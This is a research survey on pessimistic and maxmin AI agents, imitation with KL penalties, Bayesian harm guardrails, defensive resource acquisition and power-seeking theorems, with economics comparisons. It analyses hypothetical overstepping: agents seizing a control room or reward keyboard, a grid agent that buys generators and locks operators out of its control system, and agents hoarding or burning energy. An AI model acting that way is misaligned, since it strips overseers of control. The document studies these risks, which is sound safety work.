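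The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½. However close β is to 1, the agent settles into choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer could eventually tell it from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. This guarantee still permits anything the mentor might do once in a million tries.

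It is an open question whether the agent would also outperform a human mentor in a complex world. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would, because people often fail to use patterns that their observations make 99 percent certain, and a 99 percent pessimistic agent would use them. But the guarantee in the first row of the table requires a β of 0.9999999, and an agent that pessimistic can rely only on patterns that are more than 99.99999 percent certain. The argument that the agent is useful therefore assumes much less pessimism than the argument that it is safe.

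Cohen and Hutter call an event *possibly instrumentally useful* if some policy that causes it has a positive value for the agent. While the twin is in the set, every policy that causes an unprecedented event has a pessimistic value of zero. So, with the same probability as in the theorem, the agent has nothing to gain from causing an unprecedented event, such as taking over a control room for the first time, even as a way to get more reward later.

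Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to an agent that might tamper with its reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward, and the agent considers one model in which the reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard and another in which it is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent values seizing it no more highly than it would under the satisfaction model alone, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter present this only as a plausible motivation, because it depends on the satisfaction model being in the set.

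### The true model and its approximations

The guarantee disappears if *w* is zero, so the theorem requires realizability, the assumption that Kosoy and Appel reject. Cohen and Hutter respond by using a very large set of models, such as all computable ones. This makes the assumption easier to accept but the agent impossible to build. Their approximate algorithm examines every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. If each step had only ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward, the algorithm would have to check 10⁴⁴ futures.

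The algorithm also takes a new minimum at each step, as if the set were rectangular, whereas the agent's definition uses one model for the whole future. This can make the agent more pessimistic than the definition requires, but the safety argument still holds because the twin reduces the value of causing *E* to zero.

A practical agent would have to use a learned predictor instead of the exact calculation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines this case, where the agent's own actions determine which of the predictor's errors matter. It derives how large the errors can be without changing the agent's decisions about whether to defer to a mentor. But it also gives a counterexample showing that preserving those decisions does not guarantee that the agent avoids an event on a given task. Nobody has yet verified the paper's assumptions for trained agents.

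### Zero as the lowest reward

Step 5 works because rewards cannot be negative. Suppose they could be, and some model in the set gave −1 for every ordinary action but a positive reward for causing *E*. Causing *E* would then have a worst-case value of zero, because of the twin, and every alternative would have a value of −1, so the agent would cause *E*. When rewards cannot be negative, the lowest value such a model can give ordinary actions is also zero, and the agent then hands over to the mentor.

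Cohen and Hutter also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive number, though its models must allow for a reward of zero. The safety theorem doesn't need this assumption, but the assumption ensures that the requests for help fade. Each step with a positive reward is evidence against models that predict zero, so the zero condition occurs only finitely often. In practice, someone would have to make sure that a broken sensor or a lost connection never registers as a reward of zero.

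### Policies that never choose by chance

Step 5 requires the policy to be deterministic, because a random policy that caused *E* with probability 0.1 could keep nine tenths of its value under the twin. The table shows a single choice with two models in the set, the twin and a rival that rewards *E*.

| Policy | Value under the twin | Value under the rival | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ordinary action | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
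| Cause *E* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cause *E* with probability 2/7 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The deterministic agent takes the ordinary action. An agent that could randomise would cause *E* two times in seven. (Adding the true model to the set wouldn't change this, because its rewards are never lower than the twin's.)

Cohen and Hutter restrict their agent to deterministic policies on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal. That is true for a single model, but it can fail when the agent takes a minimum over several models, as in the coin toss between Ellsberg's two bets. The theorem still holds for their agent because the restriction is part of its definition, but a designer who allowed randomisation to improve the agent's worst case would lose the guarantee.

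A similar problem arises when an action's outcome is random. An action with a 1 percent risk of an explosion keeps about 99 percent of its value under a model in which rewards stop after an explosion. The theorem protects against such an action only if the event is defined as "taking an action with at least a 1 percent risk of an explosion", which the action itself brings about.

### The mentor and the first time

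The theorem allows the mentor to cause *E*. Cohen and Hutter think we can often trust a mentor not to stumble into a complicated failure, even if the mentor wouldn't recognise it coming when watching someone else. So their mentor acts in the agent's place instead of supervising it. But the zero condition tends to hold in new situations, where a human mentor also has the least experience.

Once *E* has happened, the theorem no longer applies to it. Suppose the mentor blacks out a district during an emergency and the agent then receives a positive reward. This refutes the twin, which predicted zero, and "blacking out a district" now has a precedent. "Blacking out a district when there is no emergency" still has none, but it takes longer to describe, so its twin has less weight and a given β may not protect against that event. A long period under the mentor therefore helps by raising the probability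 of the true model, but it also sets more precedents, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Waiting, and growing step by step

Doing nothing is one of the agent's actions, so the theorem applies to it too. In a new kind of emergency, every response, including waiting, is something that has never happened before. If β is high enough, each response has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor decides. That is reasonable if the mentor can respond in time, as the formal model assumes, but a fault in a power grid may leave only seconds. With a lower β, "start the old turbine" may be simple enough for its twin to be in the set, while "keep waiting during this kind of fault" is too complex. The agent may then wait, however harmful waiting is.

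The theorem can also hold without preventing any harm. Take the event "the fire has reached the hospital", which counts as happening at that step whatever action comes next. Every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so the mentor chooses the action. The agent has not caused the event in the theorem's sense, even if it did nothing while the fire spread. The twin gives the agent some reason to act earlier, since it lowers the value of letting the fire spread. But a guarantee requires a broader event, such as "the agent takes an action after which the fire will probably reach the hospital", which must be simple enough and take little enough computation to check.

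Gradual accumulation is only a limited loophole, because events can depend on the whole history. The agent may have bought generators many times before, but owning more than a thousand would still be new. A twin exists for that milestone, and if the twin is in the set of models, the agent won't pass the milestone on its own.

β is hard to choose. The dangerous milestone may be something like "more generating capacity than the operators could take back", which takes a long description and has a small *c*. A β high enough to cover it also covers simpler milestones, such as owning an eleventh generator if the mentor only ever bought ten. The agent would then need the mentor for almost any growth. With a lower β, it can keep growing by familiar means and pass the dangerous milestone without having to ask the mentor.

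### Averages make new behaviour cheap

Another way to keep an agent close to trusted behaviour is to penalise it for departing from a model of that behaviour. Language model developers commonly train a *base model* to predict human text, then train it further for reward with a penalty on its *KL divergence* (relative entropy) from the base model. The divergence measures how much evidence an observer would expect to get that the actions came from the new policy and not from the base model.

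Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail in new situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts a trusted person's behaviour by averaging over many models of that person. In their proof, each model has a variant, much like the twins above, that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and from then on predicts a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, its weight in the average stays at roughly 2^−Δ times the original's until the event happens. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least about 2^−Δ of its probability, so an agent can switch to that policy and follow it for any length of time with a total penalty of about Δ bits.

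Cohen and Hutter's theorem and this one both depend on possibilities that the evidence can't rule out. A small weight on such a possibility is enough to make the expected loss from new behaviour small when an agent averages over its models, but it is enough to make the agent avoid that behaviour when it takes the minimum.

More training data barely helps the imitator. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation, another measure of the difference between two distributions, can be worse, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the imperfect reward, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

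They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and got more reward the more positively an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral also played the student and served as the base model. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent's total divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

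With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the agent kept receiving neutral rewards. It incurred most of the penalty in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the trained one in 89 percent of pairs at 20 nats and 85 percent at 10.

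A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent like this, so the agent probably departed further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple patterns that the base model hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm that the highest-reward policies are simple, because silence was simple for other reasons.

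### Taking the minimum over models of the mentor

They replace the average with a minimum. Suppose the imitator has two plausible models of the mentor. One gives waiting a probability of 70 percent and switching 30 percent, and the other gives them 40 and 60 percent. The pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lower of its two probabilities, 40 percent for waiting and 30 for switching, and asks for help with the remaining 30 percent. If the true model of the mentor is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates the probability of any action. Therefore, if a policy's divergence from this imitator is within a given limit, its divergence from the real mentor is too.

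*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, introduced this imitator. The true model stays in the imitator's set with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*, where α sets how improbable a model can become before it may drop out. With a *w* of 0.01, a 99 percent guarantee needs an α of 0.0001. The pessimistic agent needed 1 − β to be a thousand times smaller than this α, because its proof requires the set to contain a twin of the true model, whereas here the true model itself is enough. The imitator's restraint is also different, because it stays close to what the mentor might do, including drastic steps.

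The agent asks for help less and less often here too, though the decline may be slow. If the probability of asking is cubed at each step, the sum over all time is finite. A probability that falls as 1/√*t* would satisfy this, yet the agent would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps, and the total would grow without limit. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. They hesitate to recommend replacing it with a handful of trained models where a catastrophe is possible, since those models might all miss the same plausible behaviour.

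### A veto based on the most cautious theory

A worst-case rule can also apply to harm alone, while some other method chooses the policy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

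A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action, even if the agent's own choices affect the data.

They tested it on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. There are 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that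 averaged the probability of harm over all theories. The experiment confirms the bound, but the agent could hardly do anything at the settings where the bound gives a strong guarantee.

The guardrail checks one action at a time, so small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that accepts a 10 percent risk at every pull has a 93 percent chance of an explosion within 25 pulls. A limit of 1 percent would still allow a 22 percent chance. The guardrail also has no mentor, and if it rejects every action, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

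The twins here are a theory that predicts when harm *occurs* and one that predicts when the system *records* it. They agree while the records are accurate, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data favour the theory about records, and the guardrail may no longer give this protection.

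### Asking for help without a prior

The designs above all need a prior that includes the truth. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. The average payoff would be a poor measure, because an agent with a one in 10,000 risk at each step has an average payoff of 0.9999 but almost no chance of surviving a million steps.

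Their first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This is true even under *local generalization*, their assumption that applying the mentor's advice for one situation to another a distance *d* away causes a loss of at most *Ld*, for some fixed *L*. If *L* is 0.5 and the distance is 0.02, for example, using the advice this way adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

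The agent can become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. In that case, as the number of steps grows, the rate of requests goes to zero, and so does the total amount by which the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues does not take a minimum over models. Its restraint comes from asking for help and relying on advice about similar situations, so a designer with a safe mentor can get this kind of restraint without the worst-case rule.

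The 2024 agent's performance is judged on the situations it actually meets, even if its earlier actions led to them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, in which an action can permanently change what is possible later. The agent's regret and requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent still needs a mentor and the ability to transfer what it learns between similar states.

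## Defensive resource acquisition: the argument and its premises

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has nothing to gain from taking over a control room for the first time, because its set of models includes one in which all rewards then stop. If the agent had a different set, in which the worst case was having too little money, fuel or control, the same worst-case rule would give it a reason to get more.

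### The argument

The case for expecting defensive acquisition has four premises:

1. Some models in the set contain threats whose damage depends on what the agent controls.
2. Under those models, extra resources improve the result by more than they cost.
3. One of those models gives the lowest result if the agent acquires nothing.
4. No other model gives an equally low result if the agent does acquire the resources.

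Suppose the agent that runs the regional power grid can either carry on as usual or buy five spare generators, each of which lowers the agent's utility by 5 units. Neighbouring grids supply part of the region's power. If they cut the region off, carrying on as usual leads to 70 units of damage, and each spare generator prevents up to 15 units of that damage.

| Model | Carry on as usual | Buy five generators |
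|---|---|---|
| The neighbours keep supplying power | 100 | 75 |
| The neighbours cut off the supply | 30 | 75 |
| Lowest value | 30 | 75 |

The maxmin agent buys the generators. An expected-utility agent that gave the cut-off a 10 percent chance would value carrying on at 93 and buying at 75, so it would buy nothing. With only these two options, it would buy the generators only if it gave the cut-off more than about a 36 percent chance.

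Write *a* for the policy of acquiring and *n* for the policy of not acquiring. The maxmin agent prefers *a* exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,a}[U]\ >\ \min_{m'\in M}\mathbb{E}_{m',n}[U]\quad\text{for every } m\in M.$$

The right-hand side is the lowest result of going without, which is 30 in the example. The inequality must hold under every model, including the one that produces this lowest result, so acquiring helps under that model. The argument is therefore valid, but it is an open question whether real agents would use sets of models that satisfy its premises.

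### Threats in the models

The threats, unlike the imagined adversary, are part of what the models describe. A model might include hackers, a drought or a hostile government, and the agent prepares for whichever of these determines its worst case as if it were certain to happen.

A designer would find it hard to justify leaving such dangers out of the set if it is meant to contain every possibility the evidence leaves open, because real power grids face shortages and hackers, and spare equipment helps. Economists have long studied the same motive in households that save more because they fear bad times.

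### Whether extra resources can hurt

The premise that resources help looks almost trivial, because an agent with more resources can do everything it could do before and more besides. A short proof supports part of this intuition. Let Π be the set of policies open to the agent and Π′ a larger set that includes all of them. A policy's score is its lowest expected utility over *M*, which doesn't depend on what other policies are available. Every score in Π therefore also appears in Π′, so

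$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'}\min_{m\in M}\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}[U]\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\min_{m\in M}\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}[U].$$

Adding options never lowers a maxmin value but may leave it unchanged. The agent will give up value to acquire a new option only if the option improves the worst case by more than the amount given up.

The proof assumes that the old policies still have the same results under every model. Gaining a resource can break this assumption. Suppose someone gives the grid agent five generators and a depot full of fuel. The agent now gets a utility of 100 whether or not the neighbours cut off the supply, unless the depot explodes, which would leave it with 20. An explosion wasn't possible without the depot, so the gift has lowered the worst case from 30 to 20, even though the agent can do more than before.

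The proof applies if the agent can send the fuel back at once and doing so leaves it exactly where it was under every model, because the old worst case of 30 is then available again. Often this isn't possible. Thieves may already know about the depot, or the operators may distrust an agent that has ever owned one. Some threats can also take over the agent's resources, so every extra generator makes them stronger.

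Extra options can hurt an agent in another way if it revises its plans. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn problem, for example, the agent that updated every distribution by Bayes' rule would pay to give up its freedom to change its bet. The proof covers agents that choose a complete policy at the start and keep to it, and infra-Bayesian updating ensures that an agent keeps to its policy.

### Burning energy to keep it from the adversary

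The worst model may be one in which extra resources don't help. Suppose the grid agent's set also includes a model in which an earthquake leaves the grid with a utility of 10, whether or not the agent has bought spare generators. Both options now have a lowest value of 10, so the plain rule gives the agent no reason either to buy the generators or to refrain from buying them.

The infra-Bayesian prior, which weights separate hypotheses, restores the motive to acquire in this example if the earthquake is a hypothesis of its own. With a weight of 10 percent, the earthquake adds 1 to both scores. The other hypothesis contains both possibilities for the neighbours' supply, and it brings the totals to 28 for carrying on and 68.5 for buying. The earthquake, which the agent can do nothing about, no longer determines the whole score, so a possibility the agent can do something about affects its choice.

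In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a reader suspected that the worst-case rule might lead an agent to destroy or use up resources just to keep them from the imagined adversary. The reader asked how an agent's actions could limit the adversary at all. If the agent knows only that the next position on a chessboard will be a legal one, that position could be checkmate against it whatever it plays. The reader could think of only one kind of rule that makes the agent's choice matter, one under which actions use something up. For example, each change to a string of digits might also require turning one of the first four digits from 1 to 0. Every change the agent makes then leaves the adversary one fewer change to make.

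The post's author replied that the adversary only personifies the minimum. Without the adversary, the question is whether to spend resources to guard against the worst possibilities in the set. The author called doing so ordinary risk aversion, though in the terms used here it is closer to ambiguity aversion. The author added that a hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice if the agent loses under it no matter what it does.

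The reader then gave an example that this answer doesn't cover. A hidden superintelligence might be waiting to turn all the usable energy nearby into something horrible. It would have to obey the laws of physics, so it could do less harm if less usable energy were left. An agent worried about this might burn as much energy as it could.

The author agreed that such a hypothesis can affect the choice, and worked out when it would. Let ζ₁ be the prior weight on a normal world and ζ₀ the weight on a hostile world in which possible harm grows with the available energy. Acting normally is worth 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one. Burning energy is worth *x*₁ in the normal world and *x*₀ in the hostile one. Acting normally then scores ζ₁ and burning scores ζ₀*x*₀ + ζ₁*x*₁, so the agent acts normally if

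$$\zeta_1(1-x_1)\ \ge\ \zeta_0\,x_0.$$

The left side is the normal world's weight times the loss from burning there, and the right side is the hostile world's weight times the gain from burning there. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are both 0.6, the normal world's weight must be at least 0.6.

This reply depends on the prior. If a single hypothesis contains both worlds, the lowest value is 0.6 for burning the energy and 0 for acting normally, so the agent burns it. It would still burn the energy if doing so were worth only 0.01 in each world.

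The author expected the best policy to be mixed, with the agent acting normally and burning energy only if things go badly. Suppose such a policy is worth 0.95 in the normal world and 0.5 in the hostile one, where the warning comes a little late.

| Policy | Hostile world | Normal world | Score if ζ₁ = 0.5 | Score if ζ₁ = 0.8 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn energy at once | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
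| Act normally | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Burn energy only if things go badly | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

With either prior, the agent waits for a warning. With a plain minimum, it still burns the energy at once.

The reader also wondered whether this was just a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money from an agent by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.001. This protects an infra-Bayesian agent from far-fetched threats as long as they are separate hypotheses with small weights. Taking a plain minimum does not protect the agent once the threat is in the set.

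An agent can keep energy from a threat either by burning it or by acquiring it. If the agent can store the energy where the threat can't reach it, storing it protects the agent as well as burning it would, and leaves the agent with energy to use. Burning is better only if the threat could seize the stored energy. The reader's example therefore also supports hoarding energy.

### When acquisition is dangerous too

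The maxmin agent buys generators only if the lowest utility its models assign to buying is higher than the lowest they assign to not buying. Suppose one of its models predicts that the operators will take any large purchase as a sign of malfunction and disconnect the agent, leaving the grid with a utility of 20. The lowest utility is then 20 for buying and still 30 for not buying, so the agent buys nothing. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a model of this kind for every sufficiently simple event that has never happened before.

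This restraint can fail if the agent has other ways to acquire the same thing. The table adds the option of both buying the generators and locking the operators out of the control system.

| Model | Carry on as usual | Buy | Buy and lock the operators out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours keep supplying power | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| The neighbours cut off the supply | 30 | 75 | 70 |
| The operators react to large purchases | 100 | 20 | 60 |
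| Lowest value | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The agent now buys the generators and locks the operators out. The model in which the operators disconnect the agent was supposed to discourage acquisition, but it gives the agent one more threat to defend against. The agent would hold back only if some model gave a result of 30 or less for every way of acquiring the generators, including those that get around the operators.

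### What the power-seeking theorems cover

The argument for defensive acquisition appears to be untested. The worst-case agents in the experiments by Iyengar, by Aryal and colleagues, and by Bengio and colleagues had no resources to acquire. The closest formal results are *power-seeking theorems*, which describe when agents with many different goals tend to keep their options open.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In four of them a fruit has the highest utility, so an agent that maximises utility goes right and survives.

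A decision rule is *retargetable* if swapping utilities between outcomes can move its choice from one group of outcomes to another. Suppose *n* different swaps each turn any assignment of utilities that makes the rule choose from group *A* into one that makes it choose from group *B*, and no two of the resulting assignments are the same. Then at least *n* times as many assignments make the rule choose from *B* as from *A*. In the Pac-Man example, the utility of being eaten can be swapped with that of the cherry or the apple, so *n* is 2.

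This also holds for agents that don't maximize utility, such as those that pick the option with the lowest utility or pick at random among all the options that are good enough. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, if group *B* contains *n* relabelled copies of group *A* and the relabelling leaves the full set of options unchanged.

The maxmin rule also uses only expected utilities, but the theorem doesn't cover it directly. It gives each option a single expected utility, whereas a maxmin agent has one for every model and must know which figures belong to the same option. The main step of the proof still works. Let $x_m$ be the probabilities of the outcomes under model *m*, let *u* be the list of their utilities, and let *P* relabel the outcomes. Relabelling both the probabilities and the utilities leaves every expected utility unchanged,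 so the lowest one is unchanged too:

$$\min_m\,(Px_m)\cdot(Pu)=\min_m\,x_m\cdot u.$$

The result therefore extends to the maxmin rule if the relabelling maps the options onto one another along with everything the models predict about them. This requires being eaten to be exactly as ambiguous as reaching a fruit.

The Pac-Man example shows what happens without this symmetry. An outcome counts as uncertain here if an agent that aims for it reaches it with probability at least 0.4, and the remaining probability may go to any of the three outcomes. Since the lowest utility is 0, aiming for an uncertain outcome is worth 0.4 times its utility in the worst case.

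| Uncertain outcomes | Utility assignments under which the maxmin agent goes for a fruit |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 |
| All three | 4 of 6 |
| The two fruits | 2 of 6 |
| Being eaten | 6 of 6 |

If the models leave every outcome equally uncertain, the maxmin agent has the same tendency to try to survive as an ordinary agent. If only what it would get by surviving is uncertain, it tends to choose death, because even a moderately good outcome from death is better than the worst case of staying alive. If only death is uncertain, the agent always tries to survive. An AI agent that knows exactly what shutdown involves might be more willing to accept it than one that can't tell what will happen to its work afterwards.

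The theorem is a poor guide to defensive acquisition because it requires the set of models to be symmetric. The argument for defensive acquisition depends on models in which particular dangers harm agents with few resources more than those with many, and a set of such models will rarely be symmetric.

Retargetability also depends on what an agent can do. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach them will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave, whatever the reward, so swapping rewards can't redirect it. A very pessimistic agent might stay because its set of models always includes one in which leaving the room for the first time ends all reward. In that case, no rearrangement of the rewards outside would make it leave, and the theorem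 wouldn't apply.

### How much the theorems predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. The agents maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are random, with no bias towards any outcome. If one situation offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might extend the range in this way, but says this involves a good deal of idealisation.

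Like an expected-utility agent, a maxmin agent never does worse with more options, provided the old ones keep their results. But a guaranteed improvement requires more for a maxmin agent. The resource must extend the range of achievable results under every model at once, because if it is useless under even one model, the worst-case result may not improve.

Many pairs of situations can't be ranked this way. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

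| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily satisfied agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the demanding agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of both kinds of agent. A maxmin agent could be of either kind, because it takes a minimum over models and does not change the utilities of the outcomes.

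The theorems predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that ability helps with almost every goal. They predict less in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, several friends ordering a pizza all have absolute power over the order, because each would accept any topping that one of them suggested. The reader's hidden superintelligence is different because it competes with the agent for the same energy.

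### How far an agent would go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual evidence is not enough to justify fears of a catastrophe. Agents may not pursue power just because it helps with many goals, and agents that pursue some power might not permanently disempower humanity to get more. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

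One of Thorstad's objections is to counting utility functions. In an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so most rearrangements of its rewards favour going somewhere with more options. Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would go to Dreamland, so designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If we reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are alike, we can no longer infer much from the number of states. In any case, an agent acts on the values it has, so one that values shutdown most will shut down even if most rearrangements of its values would lead it elsewhere.

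These objections don't affect the four-premise argument, which concerns one agent with a given utility function and a given set of models. The bank example is more relevant, since the harm that an acquisition does to others can count as a loss to the agent. But the worst-case rule makes that loss easier to outweigh. Suppose an agent counts wronging its operators as a loss of 50, and doing so would prevent a loss of 70 if a certain threat is real. An expected-utility agent wrongs them only if the probability of the threat is above five sevenths. A maxmin agent wrongs them whenever the threat is real in its worst case, even if the evidence for the threat is very weak.

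Thorstad's question about degree also applies. The grid agent has no reason to buy a sixth generator, because five already prevent all the damage. Suppose instead that each extra generator reduces the damage but never eliminates it, so that the loss with *g* generators is 70/(1 + *g*). The agent then buys three generators if they are priced at 5 each, but 83 if they are priced at 0.01 each.

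## Evidence from economics: saving, insurance and monetary policy

A household saving for a bad year faces a decision much like the grid agent's purchase of spare generators. Economists have worked out what agents do in such cases when they fear their model is wrong. These agents often, but not always, do more to prepare for bad outcomes than agents that trust their model.

### Saving for a bad year

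Suppose a household earns 10 this year and somewhere from 4 to 10 next year. Savings earn no interest, and the household values both years equally. If it saves *s* and next year's income is *y*, its utility is

$$\log(10-s)+\log(y+s).$$

This is highest when consumption is the same in both years, so *s* = (10 − *y*)/2. The worst income is 4 whatever the household saves, so a maxmin household saves 3. A household sure of earning 8 saves 1.

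Ordinary risk aversion can explain part of the difference. A household that expects to earn 4 with probability one third and 10 with probability two thirds also averages 8, but it saves about 1.5. Economists call this extra amount *precautionary saving*. It arises because the value of one more unit of consumption rises faster and faster as the household gets poorer, as it does with log utility. With quadratic utility, that value rises at a constant rate and the ordinary precautionary motive disappears.

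| Household | Saving with log utility | Saving with quadratic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of earning 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Expects 4 or 10, with an average of 8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Maxmin, with income anywhere from 4 to 10 | 3 | 3 |

The maxmin household saves 3 in both columns, provided it always prefers more consumption to less. With log utility, if it then earns 8, saving too much lowers its utility as much as losing 2.5 percent of its consumption in both years would. If income falls to 4, the household that saved only 1 has the larger regret, equivalent to losing 4.2 percent of its consumption in both years.

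*Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) studies the same motive over an infinite horizon, penalizing models by their distance from a reference model instead of using a fixed set of models. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* explains the setup. Utility is quadratic, so any precautionary saving must come from the household's distrust of its reference model. The imagined adversary shifts the average of future income shocks, and the household saves more than it would if it trusted its own forecast.

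The adversary does most harm through slow, lasting changes in income, because savings can easily cover a short dip. The household therefore prepares mainly for a long decline. In QuantEcon's example, temporary shocks are twice as large as permanent ones, but the permanent ones cause 99 percent of the variance in consumption changes.

Hansen and colleagues fitted the model to American data on consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996. Such data can't show that households distrust their forecasts, because a more patient household that trusts its forecasts would make the same choices. In QuantEcon's example, a trusting household with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves exactly like a distrustful one with a discount factor of about 0.92. Asset prices could help tell the two explanations apart.

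There is also a limit to how much distrust is reasonable. Hansen and colleagues suggest that fear of the worst-case model is plausible if a statistical test would confuse it with the reference model more than 20 percent of the time. For the distrustful household in the example, the error rate is 33 percent with ten years of quarterly data but only 2 percent with forty years, so a household with the longer record would have to give up much of its fear.

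These results also depend on savings being safe. Suppose instead that the household knows it will earn 8 next year but fears it may lose up to half of what it saves. The maxmin household then saves nothing, while a household that trusted its bank would save 1. The rule no longer leads to large savings because the ambiguity is now about the savings themselves rather than income.

### Limiting a loss and preventing one

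The grid agent's spare generators limit the damage if the neighbours cut off the supply, but they don't make a cut-off less likely. Economists call spending that limits a loss *self-insurance* and spending that makes a loss less likely *self-protection*, and ambiguity aversion affects the two differently.

Suppose an agent with log utility has 100 and may lose 80. The chance of the loss is somewhere between 10 and 50 percent. The table shows the most that a maxmin agent and an expected-utility agent would each pay for various measures. The expected-utility agent puts the chance of loss at 30 percent. Both pay whether or not the loss occurs.

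| Measure | Expected utility, 30% chance | Maxmin, 10–50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the risk entirely | 38.3 | 55.3 |
| Cut the loss from 80 to 60 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| Halve the chance of the loss | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Lower the chance by ten percentage points | 7.7 | 5.5 |

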